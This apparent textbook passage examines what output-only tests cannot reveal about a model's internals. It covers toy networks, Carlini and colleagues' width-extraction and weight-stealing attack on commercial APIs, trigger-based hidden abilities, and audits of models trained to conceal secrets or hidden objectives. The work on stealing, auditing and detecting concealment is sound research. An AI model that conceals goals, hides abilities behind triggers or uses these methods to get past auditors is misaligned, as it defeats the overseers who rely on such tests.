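Better controls would make most of the tests described so far more informative. But some facts about a model's internal computation do not affect its outputs, so no output test can recover them. The simplest case is inert computation, which changes no output on any input. Two very small networks are enough to prove that nobody can detect it from outputs alone.

### Two networks with the same outputs

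Network A takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It has two internal units, s and t:

s = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

t = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = s − 2t

Network B has the same two units and a third, u, which is 1 only when the first input is 1 and the second is 0:

u = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

output = s − 2t + 0 × u

| x₁ | x₂ | s | t | u (B only) | Output of A | Output of B |
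|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B calculates u every time and then multiplies it by zero. Suppose an observer can send as many inputs as they like and choose each one after seeing the earlier outputs. The first input is the same for A and B, because no output has come back yet. Both networks return the same output, so the observer picks the same second input, and so on. The observer ends up with the same record in both cases and has to reach the same verdict. If the observer makes some choices at random, each possible record is as likely with A as with B. A procedure that reports the extra unit in B 90% of the time will therefore also falsely report it in A 90% of the time.

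The same argument applies to a language model. If an engineer adds a unit to one layer and sets all its outgoing weights to zero, every token probability stays the same.

The proof covers only outputs. An extra unit takes a little time and electricity, so someone who can measure these might notice it. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Wei and colleagues showing that an attacker on the same server as a model can recover the sizes of its hidden layers. These sizes might reveal that an extra unit exists, but probably not what it computes.

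Weights of exactly zero are probably rare in trained models, but a tiny weight can hide a feature almost as well. If a feature adds 0.001 to the log-odds of one of two equally likely answers, the probability of that answer rises from 50% to 50.025%. An observer who sees only sampled replies would need about 63 million for each version of the prompt to detect the difference, according to the sample-size formula for separate groups.

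### Different procedures with the same answers

Computation that a network depends on can be just as hard to identify. Network C uses u from network B and its mirror image, v:

v = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

output = u + v

C gives the same outputs as A and B on all four possible inputs. But C depends on u, because without it the output for (1, 0) would be 0 instead of 1. The same four outputs can therefore come from a network that never computes u, one that computes u but doesn't use it, or one that depends on it.

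An observer who could send fractions could easily tell A from C. With both inputs at 0.5, A outputs 1 and C outputs 0. Language models don't allow this because they only accept whole tokens as input. Carlini and colleagues give this as one reason earlier methods of copying a network's weights, which rely on tiny changes to the input, don't work on language models.

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore studied machines that can be tested only by sending in symbols and reading the symbols that come out. Each machine has a finite number of internal states, and its current state determines how it responds to the next symbol. Moore proved that no finite experiment can fully identify an unknown machine, because some machine that behaves differently would have given the same outputs in that experiment. After 1,000 inputs, for instance, the machine might continue as before, or it might reverse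 all its outputs from the next input onwards.

A machine that reverses its outputs at that point needs about a thousand states to keep count. Moore also proved that a finite experiment can identify a machine's behaviour if the experimenter knows how many states it has and that it can get from any state to any other. The experimenter still can't tell how the machine is built, because machines built from different parts can behave identically.

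Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, in a dispute over mental images. Some thought that people store images in a picture-like form, and others that they store abstract statements about what an image contains. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone can't settle this. He divided a theory of the mind into three processes: E encodes a stimulus S in some internal form, T transforms the result, and D turns it into a response. Now let f be a rule that translates every internal state into another format without losing any distinctions, and let f⁻¹ translate it back. A rival theory can then use these processes, where the rightmost operation comes first:

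E* = f E

T* = f T f⁻¹

D* = D f⁻¹

Each f⁻¹ cancels the f before it, so the rival gives the same response to every stimulus:

D* T* E*(S) = D f⁻¹ f T f⁻¹ f E(S) = D T E(S)

Anderson applied this to an experiment by Cooper and Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and judged whether it was normal or a mirror image. People may do this by turning a mental picture of the letter upright in small steps and comparing it with a stored one. In Anderson's alternative, they store the letter as a list of lines and angles, and change the number for its tilt in equally small steps. Both procedures take longer when the letter is more tilted. If each step takes the same time in both, we can't tell from reaction times which procedure people use, either.

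Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem doesn't support Anderson's conclusion, and listed five fallacies in the argument, including the claim that behavioural data can't distinguish between models. Anderson proved that every theory has some rival, but the rival's processes may be contrived to fit. Theories that people have actually proposed often make different predictions, and a test can then refute one of them. Anderson noted that disproving a model also disproves every model equivalent to it.

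In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds conversations by searching a list. A person can type only a finite number of different texts in an hour, so there are finitely many possible hour-long conversations. In principle, a large team could list every conversation in which one party's remarks are sensible. After each remark from a person, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and outputs the next line of that conversation.

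Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that intelligence therefore depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Whichever is right, an observer can't tell from a sensible reply alone whether the system worked it out or found it in a list.

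Block also described a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. A closed service that secretly forwarded difficult questions to another company's model could mislead an observer in the same way.

### How much size, depth and training data exclude

Nobody could build Block's machine, because its list of possible conversations would be too long. If a person chose from only 1,000 possible remarks at each of 30 turns, the list would need 10⁹⁰ branches, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. By comparison, DeepSeek V3's 671 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, hold about 10¹³ bits. Real models have limited size, depth and training data, and each of these limits excludes some rival explanations.

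A large model can have room for a complete table of answers, even when the table has millions of entries. In Baherwani and colleagues' multiplication test, there are about 40 million possible pairs of four-digit numbers if we ignore order. A table of their products would take about a billion bits, which is a ten-thousandth of DeepSeek V3's capacity. A table for eight-digit numbers would need about 20,000 times DeepSeek V3's capacity, so a model of that size that multiplied eight-digit numbers reliably couldn't be using a complete table. It might still use small tables for parts of the calculation and combine the results.

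A better argument against the four-digit table is that ordinary text probably contains few of these products. But the owner of a closed model may have added millions of computer-generated calculations to its training data. Tests that use invented facts, like Balesni and colleagues' experiments, rule out memorised combinations much more reliably.

A model's depth can rule out computations that need many steps in sequence. Suppose a 60-layer model reliably adds 100 numbers in a single pass. If each addition takes at least one layer, the model can't be adding them one at a time, because that would take 99 layers. Adding the numbers in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, would take only seven rounds. But there are many ways to pair the numbers, and they all give the same total, so the total doesn't show which one the model used.

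Wrong answers can narrow the possibilities further. A model that recalls products from text should make the fewest mistakes on pairs that often appear in print, such as 2,500 and 4,000, while one that calculates them should make more mistakes when there are many digits to carry. An observer could test both predictions with unfamiliar problems that have few carries and familiar ones that have many.

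None of these limits rules out a change of internal format that keeps all the information. If we double u and v in network C and halve the weights applied to them, this changes the internal values but not the outputs, size or depth. In Anderson's terms, the doubling is f. An observer may therefore have good evidence that a model computed which capital a question referred to, but much less about how the model represented that capital.

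### What a clean test record rules out

Even when a hidden process does affect the outputs, an observer may not try an input that reveals it. Suppose that an observer tests whether a model ever reveals a word from its hidden instructions, and the word appears in none of 1,000 independent trials. If the true rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

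p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The observer can therefore conclude that the rate is below about 0.3%, but for a widely used service that could still be 3,000 in every million requests. Lower rates are easy to miss. At a true rate of 0.1%, the observer has a 37% chance of seeing nothing in 1,000 trials, and at 0.01% the chance is 90%.

The limit also holds only if the scorer detects every case. If it detects only half of them, for instance because the model sometimes reveals the word in another language, the limit doubles to about 0.6%.

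The limit is much looser if the 1,000 trials are repeated samples of only 20 prompts. If the effect always appears on some kinds of prompt and never on others, the upper limit on the share of prompts that show it is about 14%.

All these limits apply only to inputs like those tested. Researchers have trained models that hide an ability unless a particular trigger appears in the prompt. If the trigger is a string of eight lowercase letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and 1,000 random guesses will almost certainly miss it. Testing a million more ordinary prompts would tighten the limit for ordinary prompts but provide almost no evidence about the trigger.

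When an effect appears only as a difference between two versions of a prompt, the observer needs a confidence interval for that difference instead. If both versions produce the same answer in all 1,000 pairs tested, the 0.3% limit applies to the share of pairs whose answers would differ. It doesn't limit changes in probability that leave the recorded answer the same.

### Measuring a model's width from its outputs

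Outputs can sometimes reveal unexpected details of a model's structure. Carlini and colleagues used them to find a model's hidden width, the number of values in the vector at each position.

The method uses the last step of a language model, where a matrix W turns the final vector r, with d values, into scores z for all V tokens:

z = W r

W has V rows and d columns, and V is usually much larger than d. In Meta's early Llama models, for example, V is 32,000 and d is between 4,096 and 8,192. The V scores can therefore vary in at most d independent ways.

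Suppose the width is 2 and the vocabulary has four tokens. If the vector (1, 0) gives the scores (1, 0, 1, 2) and the vector (0, 1) gives (0, 1, 1, −1), then (3, 2) must give three times the first list plus twice the second, which is (3, 2, 5, 4). An observer who never sees the vectors can still discover that every further list of scores is a combination of the first two, and infer that the width is at least 2.

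For n prompts, put the n final vectors side by side in a matrix R and the n lists of scores in a matrix Z. Then

Z = W R

rank(Z) ≤ d

The rank is the number of linearly independent columns. It equals d if W and R both have rank d, which normally requires at least d sufficiently varied prompts. The observer therefore adds prompts until the rank stops rising.

Computers round numbers, so the lists never depend on one another exactly. Carlini and colleagues instead calculated singular values, which measure how much the scores vary in each independent direction, and looked for the largest relative drop from one value to the next. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came almost exactly at 2,048 once they had used slightly more prompts than that. Their estimate was within one of the true width for five of six open models.

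The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, but the method estimated 757. Carlini and colleagues found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. The other 11 add nothing to the scores, so this method can't detect them, just as no observer can detect u in network B. In general, the rank is a lower limit on the width.

Commercial services didn't return complete lists of scores, but some returned log-probabilities for the most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. A large enough bias b brings a token i into the returned list. Its log-probability minus that of an unbiased reference token is then z_i + b − z_ref, and subtracting b gives the original difference in scores. Repeating this for more than d tokens gives enough information to find the width.

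With this kind of access, Carlini and colleagues confirmed that OpenAI's older models ada and babbage had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also recovered both models' final matrices for under $20, except for an unknown change of internal format. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they found the exact width for under $200 and estimated that recovering the matrix would cost less than $2,000.

The unknown format is Anderson's problem in matrix form. For any invertible matrix G with d rows and d columns,

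W r = (W G)(G⁻¹ r)

so the scores can't show whether the model uses W and r or the two transformed versions. The method recovers the space of possible scores very precisely, but it doesn't reveal what any number in the hidden vector means.

After learning of the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their services in ways that made it harder or more expensive to carry out. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes another defence, which adds changes to the scores so that their rank no longer reveals the width. These changes have to be small enough to keep the model useful.

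### Models trained to keep a secret

The proofs don't tell us how often outside observers miss something important in practice. Researchers can measure this by training a model to hold a known secret and then comparing methods for finding it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, did this with three kinds of model:

- One gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never said it.
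- One followed an instruction that the prompt contained in Base64, a simple encoding of text, but wouldn't reveal it.
- One gave answers that suited either a man or a woman, but denied knowing the user's gender.

The first and third were versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B, and the second was a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Cywiński and colleagues first checked that each model had learned its secret. For example, the third model had to choose between two answers to a question. The correct answer depended on the user's gender, which the question did not reveal. All three kinds did far better than the original models and about as well as an original model with the secret in its prompt.

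A smaller model then acted as auditor and tried to guess the secret. It was told what kind of secret to look for and given the result of one method at a time.

The most effective methods used only inputs and outputs. In one, the researchers supplied the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In the other, which Marks and colleagues had suggested earlier, they had the model write the user's side of the conversation. A model that has learned to keep a secret as an assistant may not keep it when writing as the user. With direct questions about the secret, the auditor using these methods succeeded over 90% of the time for both the encoded instruction and the user's gender.

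These two figures aren't directly comparable. The auditor had one guess at the gender. Since the results cover models trained for each gender, always guessing the same gender would have scored 50%. The auditor had five guesses at the encoded instruction, and GPT-4 scored the closest guess for similarity in meaning.

Methods that read the model's internal activity also helped the auditor in these two settings, but less. Cywiński and colleagues used the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, which break a vector down into features that people can often interpret. The researchers suggest that the model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case the secret may not appear in its activity. On ordinary prompts, where the model had to use its secret to reply, the internal methods clearly improved the auditor's guesses in most settings.

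Almost no method revealed the secret word when the auditor asked for it directly. Training had strongly suppressed the English word, and results improved when the researchers asked for it in another language. An observer who tried only English would have greatly underestimated what outputs could reveal.

The way researchers build a test model can also favour one type of method. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations. This biased the models' activity towards the secret and made internal methods look unrealistically good at finding the word. Secrets that arise during a company's normal training may be spread more widely through a model and be harder to read.

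In a 2025 study, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it, then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed. One failure is weak evidence about methods that rely only on querying the model. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, the comparison also doesn't show how much access to the weights alone helped.

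The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because their tasks differed. Cywiński and colleagues' auditor knew it was looking for a word, an instruction or a gender, while the four teams had to work out what was wrong with the model. Starting the model's reply with "My secret is:" works well when the model has a short secret to state, but may be much less useful when neither the observer nor the model has a simple description of the behaviour. It also requires a service that still lets users supply the start of a reply.

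### Readable but unused information

Even with internal access, a researcher may need to change a value to learn whether a model uses it. A researcher can read u perfectly in networks B and C, and for any given input it has the same value in both. The difference appears only when the researcher changes u. For the input (1, 0), setting u to zero leaves B's output at 1 but changes C's from 1 to 0.

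One of Cywiński and colleagues' control conditions may be an example of a model barely using information that can be read from its activity. The activity of the original Llama model, before any training on secrets, helped the auditor slightly in guessing the encoded instruction. Llama could already decode some Base64, but it was far worse at following encoded instructions than it was after the extra training. It may have decoded part of an instruction without acting on it.

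Readable information can also mislead an auditor. In the gender model, one method sometimes found words for both men and women. This method compared the model's vectors with those of individual tokens, so it may have detected the topic of gender without identifying which gender the model had learned.

Changing an internal value gives better evidence of whether a network uses it than reading the value does, but a change that has no effect can still wrongly suggest that the value is unused. Suppose a version of network C holds two copies of u and uses whichever is larger. Setting only one copy to zero doesn't change the output, but setting both to zero changes the output for (1, 0). The same problem may arise in a language model that holds information in several forms, as Claude did with the language of the Spanish passage.
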